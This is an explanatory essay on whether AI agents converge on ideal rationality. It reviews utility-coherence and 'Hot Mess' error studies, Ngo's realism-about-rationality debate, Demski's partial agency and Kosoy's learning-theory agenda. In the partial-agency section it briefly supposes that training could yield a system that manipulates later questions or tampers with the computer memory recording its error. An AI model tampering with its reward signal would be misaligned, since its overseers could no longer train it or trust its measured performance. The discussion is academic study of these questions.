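The experiment provides good evidence of growing transitivity, but much weaker evidence of completeness. Mazeika and colleagues treat more decisive choices as a sign of more complete preferences. But a model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot report that it has no preference, and if it answers at random, it could be indifferent or have a gap in its preferences. To tell which, the researchers would have to improve one option slightly, like adding $10 to the piano, and see whether the model then chose it reliably, as an indifferent model would. Benavoli and colleagues make a related complaint about language model training, which often relies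 on forcing people to choose between two answers.

#### Discounting the future

In one respect, the larger models moved away from the ideal. Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 immediately and various amounts up to five years later, then compared the answers with two formulas. Under *exponential* discounting, each month of delay reduces a payment's value by the same percentage. Under *hyperbolic* discounting, the percentage is large at first and then shrinks. The hyperbolic formula fitted larger models better than smaller ones, and the exponential formula fitted them worse.

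Mazeika and colleagues emphasise that hyperbolic discounting gives considerable weight to the distant future. But it can also make an agent reverse its choices as time passes. Suppose an agent divides the value of a payment by 1 + 0.2t, where t is the delay in months. It values $1,000 in 12 months at $294 and $1,100 in 13 months at $306, so it prefers to wait for the larger payment. A year later, the $1,000 is available immediately and the agent values the $1,100 at only $917, so it prefers the $1,000. A trader could charge it a small fee to switch to the larger payment and another to switch back. An exponential discounter would never reverse its choice in this way. The models answered questions at a single point in time, so the experiment doesn't show that they would accept these trades.

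#### Do the models converge on the same goals?

The fitted utilities of larger models were also more similar to each other. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models' training data overlap. If so, the similarity doesn't show that all models approach a single agent. Models trained on different texts could converge on different preferences, and their common goal would depend on an arbitrary choice of texts.

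### Do larger models make more consistent mistakes?

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied how consistent models are when they fail, to find out whether future AI systems are more likely to pursue the wrong goal systematically or to behave erratically.

They divided a model's error into two parts, *bias* and *variance*. A kitchen scale that always reads 10 grams too high has bias but no variance. A scale that reads 10 grams too high half the time and 10 grams too low the other half has variance but no bias, because its average reading is correct. Both have the same average squared error, 100. In general,

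error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by error. It is 0 for the first scale and 1 for the second.

They usually tested each model at least 30 times on every question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, programming problems, and questions about AI safety. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3.

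Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. This might be because harder questions require more thought, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the *same* question. The longer attempts were about as accurate on average, but their errors were much less consistent.

The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that searches step by step for the minimum of a function. Bias and variance both fell as the networks grew, but bias fell faster, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

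*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) argues that these results reveal little about incoherence in the ordinary sense. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a larger model has 0.04 and 0.06. The larger model has a quarter of the total error, but its error-incoherence is 60%, compared with 25% for the small one. The measure would also rate a system that always gives the same wrong response as perfectly coherent, because its variance is zero.

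The critique also notes that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. For Gemma 3, another family of models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. A reply on behalf of the paper conceded that the word "coherence" caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply about AI safety. The paper now uses "error-incoherence".

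Other critics have questioned what the measure captures. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding about longer reasoning, but argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* objects that a hypothesis unrelated to the models could also explain the results.

### Two kinds of consistency

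The two studies measured different things, although they seem to disagree about whether larger models are more coherent. Mazeika and colleagues compared a model's choices across different pairs of outcomes, where there was no correct answer. Hägele and colleagues mostly compared repeated attempts at the same task, which had a correct answer.

An agent can have either kind of consistency without the other. The agent that always trades A for B, B for C and C for A has no variance in its behaviour, but anyone can take its money. Conversely, a student might have perfectly transitive preferences and always want to get the right answer, but make a different mistake each time she attempts a long calculation.

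An agent can also approach the ideal while its error-incoherence rises. If its total error shrinks toward zero, its results get closer to perfect, even if nearly all of its remaining errors are random. Hägele and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models performed better at every level of difficulty, and that performance improved fastest on the hardest questions.

So the evidence suggests that larger language models act more like expected utility maximisers when they choose between described outcomes, except perhaps in how they treat time. It offers less support for the coherence argument's explanation, that agents become consistent because inconsistency leads to losses. The models that Mazeika and colleagues tested didn't gain or lose anything by their answers, and their preferences may have become more consistent simply because larger models learn the patterns in human writing more accurately.

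## Is "perfect rationality" a coherent idea?

Larger language models may be getting more consistent, but there might be no perfectly rational agent for them to approach. Richard Ngo argued for this possibility in an online debate that began in 2018. Some of his main opponents turned out to share his doubts about perfect rationality, and in 2025 he wrote that his own position had changed dramatically.

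### Momentum and fitness

Ngo began by comparing momentum with evolutionary fitness. Momentum is an object's mass multiplied by its velocity. A 2-kilogram ball moving at 3 metres per second has a momentum of 6 kilogram-metres per second, whatever it is made of. Evolutionary fitness is, roughly, how well an organism reproduces. Biologists need the concept, but they can't write a simple equation for a rabbit's fitness in terms of more basic traits. Long ears might help in a hot country but do harm in a cold one. Ngo thought a full account of fitness would require a description of the whole animal, its genes and its surroundings.

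Ngo gave the name *realism about rationality* to the view that intelligence resembles momentum. He thought people who hold this view also find it natural to believe that there is an ideal decision theory, that a body of evidence supports one objectively correct probability even for a reasoner with limited computing power, and that contradictory preferences are very bad even if they never lead to a loss. He didn't claim that all these ideas were false. He doubted the general view mainly because the intelligence we can observe, in people, animals and neural networks, is messy.

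A conversation with a friend had prompted the comparison. Ngo was willing to accept some contradictions in his moral preferences. The friend replied that if someone scaled Ngo up to run on a far larger brain, the contradictions would break his thinking. Ngo answered that a much smarter mind might still be a patchwork, and that there might be no canonical way to scale him up. Suppose a woman wants never to lie and never to hurt a friend. One scaled-up version of her might always put honesty first, another kindness, and a third might keep deciding case by case. If these are equally good ways to scale her up, there is no single agent she would become.

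Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who works on a mathematical theory of agents, objected that fitness is easy to define as an organism's expected number of descendants, and that only the word "descendant" is slightly vague. Ngo replied that we can define intelligence similarly, as expected performance on a broad range of tasks, but that such a definition measures intelligence without explaining how it works. Legg-Hutter intelligence is one such definition. We can know that a policy would score well on it without knowing how any real agent could achieve that score.

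### Perfect fitness

In 2020 Ngo restated his argument, starting by distinguishing two kinds of understanding. Ohm's law implies that 12 volts across a resistance of 4 ohms drives a current of 3 amperes. People could use this law before anyone knew that the current in a wire is a flow of electrons. Ngo would say that they understood how electricity *functions* but not its *nature*. Knowing its nature later helped explain cases that are puzzling if we think only about voltage, current and resistance.

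He had assumed that MIRI was studying how intelligence functions, but he now concluded that it hoped to discover the nature of intelligence by asking what happens as intelligence increases without bound. He wasn't sure that the same method would have led anyone to the theory of evolution. A biologist before Darwin could have imagined organisms that lived for ever or had unlimited offspring, and Thomas Malthus arguably did something similar when he studied long-term population growth. But one could also argue that the key insights came from observing actual plants and animals.

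Ngo added that even with the theory of evolution, the extreme cases of fitness don't make sense. He gave little argument for this, but bacteria illustrate the difficulty. If a bacterium weighs a trillionth of a gram, and it and all its descendants divide every 20 minutes, they will weigh more than 3,000 Earths after two days. They would run out of food long before then. Fitness depends on an environment, and a successful enough organism changes its environment drastically. It still makes sense to say that one strain is fitter than another in a particular dish, but "the fittest possible organism" does not seem to describe anything.

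Similarly, we can call one agent more intelligent than another without agreeing that perfect intelligence exists. Ngo therefore redefined realism about rationality as the view that intelligence is well defined in the limit. He treated how lawlike intelligence is as a separate question. Someone could expect to find precise laws of intelligence and still reject the idea of perfect rationality.

Ngo used "well defined" to mean well defined according to the best understanding of intelligence that we will ever have. AIXI's formula is precise, but that doesn't refute him, because the best theory might not treat AIXI as a limit of intelligence. Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI's optimality depends on the reference machine is one reason to think it wouldn't. But Ngo's definition also makes his claim harder to prove. Nobody has a general account of logical counterfactuals yet, but a better theory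 might provide one, so our present confusion doesn't show that perfect rationality is incoherent.

Ngo admitted that he had not yet made his case thoroughly. Speed has a limit, so the analogy with fitness is persuasive only if intelligence is like fitness, and not like speed, in the relevant way. One resemblance is that both can depend on others. A gazelle's fitness depends on how fast the local cheetahs run, and the best strategy in matching pennies depends on who else is playing. This dependence doesn't necessarily rule out a limit, since reflective oracles give matching pennies a consistent solution even when both players are ideal reasoners.

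### Taking the ideal apart

Abram Demski thought that Ngo had misdescribed the disagreement. He thought rationality is closer to fitness than to momentum, but that this matters little to whether we should study it. Evolutionary biologists consider fitness very important and don't seem to worry about exactly how real it is. Demski compared MIRI to someone who notices how much animals have in common, concludes that something must explain it, and urges biologists to invent the theory of evolution.

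Demski also partly agreed with Ngo about the limit. Demski works in *agent foundations*, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are. He says the field inherited the idea of perfect rationality from Bayesian decision theory and is trying to break that idea down and fit it into the physical world. He sees both *Embedded Agency* and logical induction as part of this effort.

Ngo replied that this approach won't get far if its starting point is incoherent. Demski thinks the starting point has already proved useful. People can handle many gambles sensibly by comparing expected payoffs, and statisticians rely on probability theory. Their usefulness is a good reason to keep using these tools, but it doesn't show whether they still work in the limit, just as Newton's laws are useful at everyday speeds but fail near the speed of light.

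#### Partial agency

In his series of posts *Partial Agency*, Demski (2019) tried to "disassemble" his own concept of agency. An agent's choices can affect what it cares about through several channels. A *partial agent* optimises through only some of these channels, while a full agent would use them all.

*Partial Agency* uses the definition of a Nash equilibrium as an example. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, neither gains or loses points. If only one swerves, she loses 1 point and the other driver gains 1. If neither swerves, they crash and lose 10 points each. In one equilibrium, each driver goes straight 10% of the time and loses 0.1 points on average. Neither can do better as long as the other's strategy stays the same.

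But suppose the second driver knows the first driver's habits and responds to them. If the first driver goes straight 11% of the time, the second does best by always swerving. The first driver then gains 0.11 points on average. A player who reasons in the usual way misses this opportunity, because she treats the other driver's strategy as fixed.

Another example is prediction, where a good predictor changes its beliefs to fit the world rather than trying to do the reverse. Demski explains how ordinary training could produce this behaviour. Suppose a network can answer one question in a way that loses 1 point but makes the next question 10 points easier. Training strengthens whichever parts of the network answer the second question well, even if they did not cause the manipulation. The parts that did cause it take the full loss but share the benefit, so training tends to weaken them. Reinforcement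 learning is different because it explicitly credits actions for later rewards.

Wei Dai doubted that training would reliably have this effect. Training might instead produce a system whose goal is to minimise the error its computer records, and a capable enough system could do this by tampering with the computer's memory. Another researcher replied that training was more likely to produce simpler goals, since a system needs a detailed model of its own computer to have a goal about a particular location in memory.

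Demski had assumed that all agents would eventually become full agents, because a partial agent leaves opportunities unused. He came to doubt this because an agent learns by facing similar situations many times and getting feedback, so training usually divides time into episodes or gives distant rewards less weight. The agent then gets largely no reward for effects that carry over from one episode to the next. He concluded that selection produces partial agents by default, and suggested that full agency may be an idealisation that "doesn't really make sense on close examination".

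He mentions, for instance, that as agents discount the future less and less, there is not always a well-defined agent at the limit. Suppose an agent can collect a single payment, worth $1 on the first day, $2 on the second, and so on. If it discounts the future by 5% a day, it does best to collect on day 19 or 20. If it discounts by 1% a day, it should wait until day 99 or 100. An agent that doesn't discount has no best day, because it can always get another dollar by waiting one more day, but it gets nothing if it waits forever. As the discount rate approaches zero, the best day keeps getting later and does not approach a best choice for the agent that doesn't discount.

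Demski does not claim that every learning process produces partial agents, since agents that can bind themselves in advance, for example, might approach full agency. He thinks the distinction between partial and full agency is crude and probably confused. It would be odd to call an agent partial for refusing to tamper with its own reward signal, which most people would consider sensible. So a full agent need not be a perfect one. To define a perfect agent, we would have to decide which channels of influence it should use, and decision theorists disagree about this. Demski places CDT closer to partial agency than EDT, because fewer kinds of influence are legitimate under CDT.

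### Exact theories of vague things

Kosoy replied to Ngo that vague concepts can support exact mathematical models. She pointed out that even momentum loses its usual definition in some curved spacetimes of general relativity. "Atom" and "demand" are even less precise, yet physicists and economists build successful models with them.

Daniel Filan, another AI researcher, gave an example from the theory of evolution itself. In its simplest form, the *Price equation* is

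Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where z is a trait, w is an organism's number of offspring, and a bar means an average. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Suppose half the birds in a population have beaks 10 millimetres long and leave two offspring each, while the other half have 12-millimetre beaks and leave three. The covariance is 0.5 and the average number of offspring is 2.5. If offspring inherit their parents' beaks exactly, the average beak will therefore grow by 0.2 millimetres, from 11 to 11.2. We can calculate this without knowing why birds with longer beaks have more offspring.

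This answers Ngo's original comparison well, because it shows that a concept as messy as fitness can belong to an exact theory. But it doesn't answer his later argument, because the equation doesn't require a perfectly fit bird to exist.

Filan once wrote in a comment that he expected a theory of bounded rationality about as neat as electromagnetism, which itself relies on materials science because different materials respond differently to electric fields. He later marked the comment as no longer endorsed, so we can't take it as his present view.

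#### What the theory would be for

Kosoy compares a theory of intelligence to complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory they require as they get larger. A programmer who learns that her problem takes exponential time still doesn't know how to write the program, but she knows that it will only work for small inputs or special cases. A theory of intelligence could similarly sort agents by their general properties and establish what guarantees are possible. Kosoy does not expect it to predict exactly what an agent will do, since any program that could do this would in effect be another copy of the agent.

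Ngo doubted that conclusions at this level would be much use. Mathematical models of evolution can show that species adapt faster when predators are present, but they don't help anyone build a better bird. A similar conclusion about AI might be that agents with more computing power do better in new environments.

Kosoy thought birds were a misleading example, because anyone trying to improve one has to work with evolution's messy design. An engineer building something like a bird from scratch might need a theory of machines that maintain and copy themselves. Kosoy's own example was cryptography. People have used codes since ancient times, but as late as the 1930s there was almost no theory of them. Today cryptographers can show that many different systems are secure if a few well-studied conjectures are true. The conjectures haven't been proven yet, but relying on them is still much better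 than having to trust each system separately.

#### Beneath physics

Kosoy also gave a reason to expect the theory to be simple. We expect the laws of physics to be simple, but not an equation for the coast of Africa, which is only one of countless possible coastlines. A particular brain is like that coast, but she argued that rationality in general is even more fundamental than physics, because it includes the rules we use to discover the laws of physics.

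Ngo was not convinced. He replied that we can use mathematics to analyse noughts and crosses, even though mathematics is much more complicated than the game. Similarly, the fact that intelligence lets us understand physics does not show that intelligence is simple.

Kosoy expects only the lowest level of the theory to be simple. She compares science to a tower in which each floor adds detail to the one below. The requirement that an agent run in polynomial time belongs near the bottom, because it doesn't depend on which ordinary computer runs the agent. A limit on the exact number of steps does depend on the machine, so it belongs on a higher and messier floor. The agents that people build have particular hardware and goals, so they belong higher still. Even with a simple theory of the lowest floor, we might not know which of these agents is best.

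### Learning theory without a perfect agent

*The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023* describes Kosoy's research programme, which aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. She hopes this theory will help make AI safe. The introduction to *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* gives one motive for such work, which is that without precise definitions, people who disagree about whether a machine has goals or understands something can only appeal to their intuitions.

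The programme builds on *learning theory*, which studies the kinds of environment an agent can learn to do well in, and how quickly. One common measure is *regret*, the reward an agent loses because it didn't know the environment from the start. Suppose an agent's regret is 100 points after 1,000 rounds and 200 points after 4,000. The total has doubled, but the average per round has halved, from 0.1 to 0.05. If the average keeps falling towards zero in every environment of a given kind, the agent can learn that kind of environment. We can prove that an agent achieves this, or that no agent could, without first deciding which agent is best overall.

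Learning is easiest when time divides into separate episodes and the agent can start afresh after each one. It is much harder when the environment contains *traps*, mistakes that the agent can't undo, as in Hutter's example of heaven and hell. In the programme, traps are an open problem with two parts. Finding the best policy for a given prior becomes computationally intractable, even if the agent considers only a few small, deterministic environments. It is also unclear what it means to learn an environment in which the agent may be unable to recover from its first mistake.

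A reader of Kosoy's agenda suggested an answer based on how people deal with danger. Someone nervous of an unfamiliar object can poke it with a stick, and a scientist can test a worrying theory with the safest experiment that would give evidence about it. These methods rely on the world being regular enough that dangers come with some warning. The reader thinks life would probably not evolve in a world without such regularities. But a theory that relies on them still needs an assumption about the environment, much as AIXI needs a prior.

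Another part of the programme, *infra-Bayesianism*, is meant for agents whose hypotheses may all be false. Suppose the proportion of heads in a very long series of coin tosses never settles and keeps swinging between 40% and 60%, so that no single probability describes the coin well. An infra-Bayesian agent can use the whole range and judge each action by its worst expected result within that range. It can then have a true belief about the coin without a complete model of it.

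Kosoy has also proposed measuring how strongly an agent pursues a goal, roughly by how complicated a program has to be to achieve the goal equally well. One reader pointed out that this measure might give a low score to a short program that is a very powerful optimiser because it searches through an enormous number of possibilities, as AIXItl does. Kosoy agreed, and said that a realistic version would have to account for computing time as well as program length.

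She is fairly optimistic that the programme can succeed, but says that most of the work remains and that she can't tell whether a solution will arrive in time. Her husband, Marcus Ogren, thinks the programme is more likely to provide tools and warnings that help other safety researchers than to produce an AI with a proof that it is safe.

### Does the best method have to be simple?

One participant in the debate with Ngo had started to doubt that intelligence has a simple theory, and used matrix multiplication to illustrate why. A matrix is a table of numbers, and the standard method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. Mathematicians have found methods that take about n^2.8 and n^2.4 steps, but each is more complicated than the one before. If algorithms get more complicated as they get better even for such a tidy problem, we shouldn't expect the best algorithms for thinking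 to be simple.

The improvements can be large. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, leaving aside constant factors, the number of steps falls as follows.

| Growth in steps | Steps for n = 1,000 |
|---|---|
| n³ | 1,000,000,000 |
| n^2.8 | about 250,000,000 |
| n^2.4 | about 16,000,000 |
| n² | 1,000,000 |

The number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices can't grow more slowly than n², because the answer contains n² numbers. Kosoy replied that there is some lowest exponent, known as ω (omega), that methods can approach, and that most mathematicians who study the problem think it is 2. She considered two possibilities, and thought we would understand matrix multiplication in either case. There might be an algorithm that gets as close as we like to ω and is simple enough for people to understand. Or the algorithms might become endlessly more complicated as they approach ω, in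 which case she would expect mathematicians to be able to prove this.

In the second case, there would be a limit to how well any algorithm could do, but no algorithm would reach it. The value of ω would not depend on the choice of programming language, and algorithms would get closer to it, but there would be no "perfect matrix multiplier". Intelligence might be similar, with a precise limit to what agents can achieve with given resources but no perfect agent. Legg's proof that very powerful predictors have to be complicated suggests that this is a serious possibility.

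The other participant answered that some algorithms, possibly including human intelligence, may be too complicated to prove anything useful about. Kosoy thinks neural networks are hard to understand mainly because the field is young. Technology has preceded theory in other fields, as when people made cannons before Newton and engines before thermodynamics. Ngo observed that, to his knowledge, learning theory had not played an important part in the success of deep learning.

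Everyone agrees on the right answer to a matrix multiplication, so ω can measure how fast an algorithm computes it. An equivalent number for intelligence would first require agreement about which environments matter and how much.

### How much can we build on an imprecise theory?

Rohin Shah was more concerned with whether a theory of rationality could be precise enough to build on. Someone who writes "x + y" in Python doesn't have to think about machine code, and someone who writes machine code doesn't have to think about transistors. Engineers can stack many such layers because each one almost always works as described. If each layer worked only 95% of the time, and failures were independent, ten layers would all work only about 60% of the time.

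Shah thinks an imprecise theory can still support conclusions about things it directly describes. The theory of evolution, for example, helps explain why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective. But people could not have built a search engine on a theory that imprecise, because many layers separate a search engine from the logic gates it runs on. A theory of ideal agents would have to change how people do machine learning, and those changes would have to affect how advanced AI turns out. Shah guessed that no theory of rationality would be precise enough for this.

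Filan replied that some imprecise theories have supported impressive results. Advice based on theories of management has made companies in developing countries more productive, and the founders of the United States used an incomplete theory of liberty to design a government. He also pointed out that a layer can correct errors in the one below. If a component fails 5% of the time, three copies that fail independently and decide by majority vote will fail less than 1% of the time. Shah answered that we would need a good idea of how large the errors could be, and theories of deep learning rarely provide this.

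Demski thought the theory could be useful even if it didn't predict a system's behaviour accurately. In computer security, an argument that a system is safe should depend on only a few assumptions, each very likely to be true. Shah agreed that such assumptions are needed, but said they have to be about the system people actually build, and that an abstract theory makes those assumptions hard to state.

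Some researchers want a better theory of how training shapes AI systems. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) supports this work and argues that without such a theory, developers are essentially building powerful AI by trial and error.

Shah's objection is about usefulness, so even if he is entirely right, that would not show that perfect rationality is incoherent. A perfect agent could exist and be no help to engineers. Engineers could also learn a lot from a theory of limited agents that never led to a perfect one.

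### Can experiments settle it?

In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) describes his field as neither quite mathematics nor quite science. He wants to understand agents in the real world, but he spends his time reading mathematics and trying to prove theorems, and he can't think of an experiment that would help. The powerful agents that concern him don't exist yet. He thinks he and his colleagues already have enough experience of agents in general but don't yet understand it.

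Altair's main comparison in *Agent foundations* is with the theory of computation. People invented programming languages that could express any computation before they had built computers to run them, and they have also worked out much of the theory of quantum computing in advance. Readers corrected Altair's claim that Alan Turing developed his theory to build better computers. Turing's 1936 paper was about a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert, and his practical work on computers came later. The theory still came before the machines, but it is a weaker example of researchers deliberately preparing for a technology.

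An anonymous critic replied that elegant theories are easy to find but very few describe the world, and that we remember the pure mathematics that later proved useful and forget the rest. The critic suggested that researchers could test a theory of agents on people, who are the most intelligent agents we know, and on language models, which are easy to experiment with. If a theory doesn't apply to either, the critic saw no reason to expect it to apply to the first very powerful AI systems, which may be just as messy. The critic also suspected that computation is unusual in having such a neat mathematical definition.

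Another reader, aysja, defended the value of thinking without experiments, arguing that Einstein's work on relativity, Galileo's idea of instantaneous velocity, information theory and Turing machines all owed a great deal to it. Aysja granted that most theories come to nothing, but said the same of most experiments. The critic answered that we know the successful physical theories on this list were right because they later survived experimental tests.

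Altair said that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions are realistic, and that he intends to apply his theory once he has one that makes strong claims. After a little more than three years of work, he did not yet have such a theory.

#### The comparison with string theory

Nate Showell compared agent foundations to string theory, which describes particles at energies far beyond the reach of any experiment. In his view, agent foundations similarly describes extreme levels of intelligence and makes no testable predictions about present or near-future systems. Altair denied that he was working on a theory of idealised superintelligence. He wants to know what agency is, and for the answer to produce the predictions that Showell asked for.

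Cole Wyeth, who helped extend AIXI to agents that predict themselves, predicted that language models would be fairly good at predicting the output of random programs without extra training for the task. He reported that a test confirmed this. He saw the result as evidence that the models roughly approximate Solomonoff induction, though he called the connection very loose.

This is a prediction about existing systems, so it counts against the strongest version of Showell's complaint. But it is weak evidence for a limit of intelligence, because many different predictors can find simple patterns in data without all approaching the same ideal.

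Mateusz Bagiński thought it was still an open question what kind of theory of agents to expect. Agents might turn out to be like computation, where researchers can learn a great deal by proof alone. Or they might be more like the complex systems in biology, where researchers can prove some neat results but also have to observe and simulate.

#### Ngo's change of mind

About a month after Altair's post appeared, Ngo wrote in the discussion that his views had changed dramatically over several years, and that he now endorsed something very close to what he had called rationality realism. In particular, he thought we should treat sociology, ethics and related subjects much more like physics.

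Ngo has used the term in two ways, so it's hard to know how much he is conceding. Treating sociology like physics means looking for laws, but in 2020 he had separated the search for laws from the question of whether intelligence has a limit. He also said he would have to reread his original argument to tell how close his present view was to realism.

In the same comment, Ngo endorsed another reader's description of the study of thinking as a rich field that includes Gödel's work on logic, Darwin's on evolution and Chomsky's on syntax, with many branches still to come. That reader, Kaarel, had offered it as an alternative to expecting one final theory of agents. So Ngo may now believe in a powerful science of intelligence without believing in a perfect agent. Either way, his change of mind doesn't answer his earlier argument about perfect fitness.

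### One intelligence or many?

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* that a similar disagreement exists across the field of AI. *Intelligence realists* believe intelligence is a single capacity, and that we can compare very different systems by how much of it they have. *Intelligence pluralists* believe there are many capacities, each tied to a particular body and environment, with no common scale. When larger models improve at many tasks at once, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see models getting better at the particular tests people have chosen.

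AIXI is one of the paper's main examples of realism. Its formula depends on the assumption that we can add up an agent's success in different environments. So does Legg-Hutter intelligence, which combines, say, chess and finding food in a single score. Pluralists would deny that such a total measures anything, even if everyone agreed on a reference machine.

Oldenburg and colleagues illustrate the dispute with desert ants, which find their way home by tracking how far they have walked and in which directions. This works well on featureless sand but would work badly in a forest full of obstacles, where remembering landmarks is better. A pluralist concludes that each method is best in its own environment and neither is best overall. A realist replies that both methods approximately solve the same problem of planning a route under uncertainty. The pluralist answers that human observers invented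 this description of a "single problem", and that ants and people are really solving different problems.

The ant example leaves room for a perfect navigator, since an agent with unlimited memory could know both methods and use whichever suited the terrain. The example is more troubling for realists when resources are limited, because an ant that devotes more of its brain to landmarks has less left for keeping track of distance. Realists can accept this, since Oldenburg and colleagues define realism as allowing a different optimum for each level of resources. But the best use of a small brain also depends on how its owner's time will be divided between deserts and forests, so even for a fixed brain size, there is no best navigator until someone specifies that mixture.

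If pluralists count any strategy that suits its surroundings as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Oldenburg and colleagues suggest that pluralists might do better to ask how efficient a system is in its environment, or how dangerous it is to others.

People can also combine the two views. Someone might believe that a single process underlies all intelligence but test AI systems separately on each kind of task, because nobody yet has a good universal measure. Another person might believe that general laws apply to every agent without believing that all agents belong on one scale, just as the Price equation applies to both bacteria and birds without ranking them.
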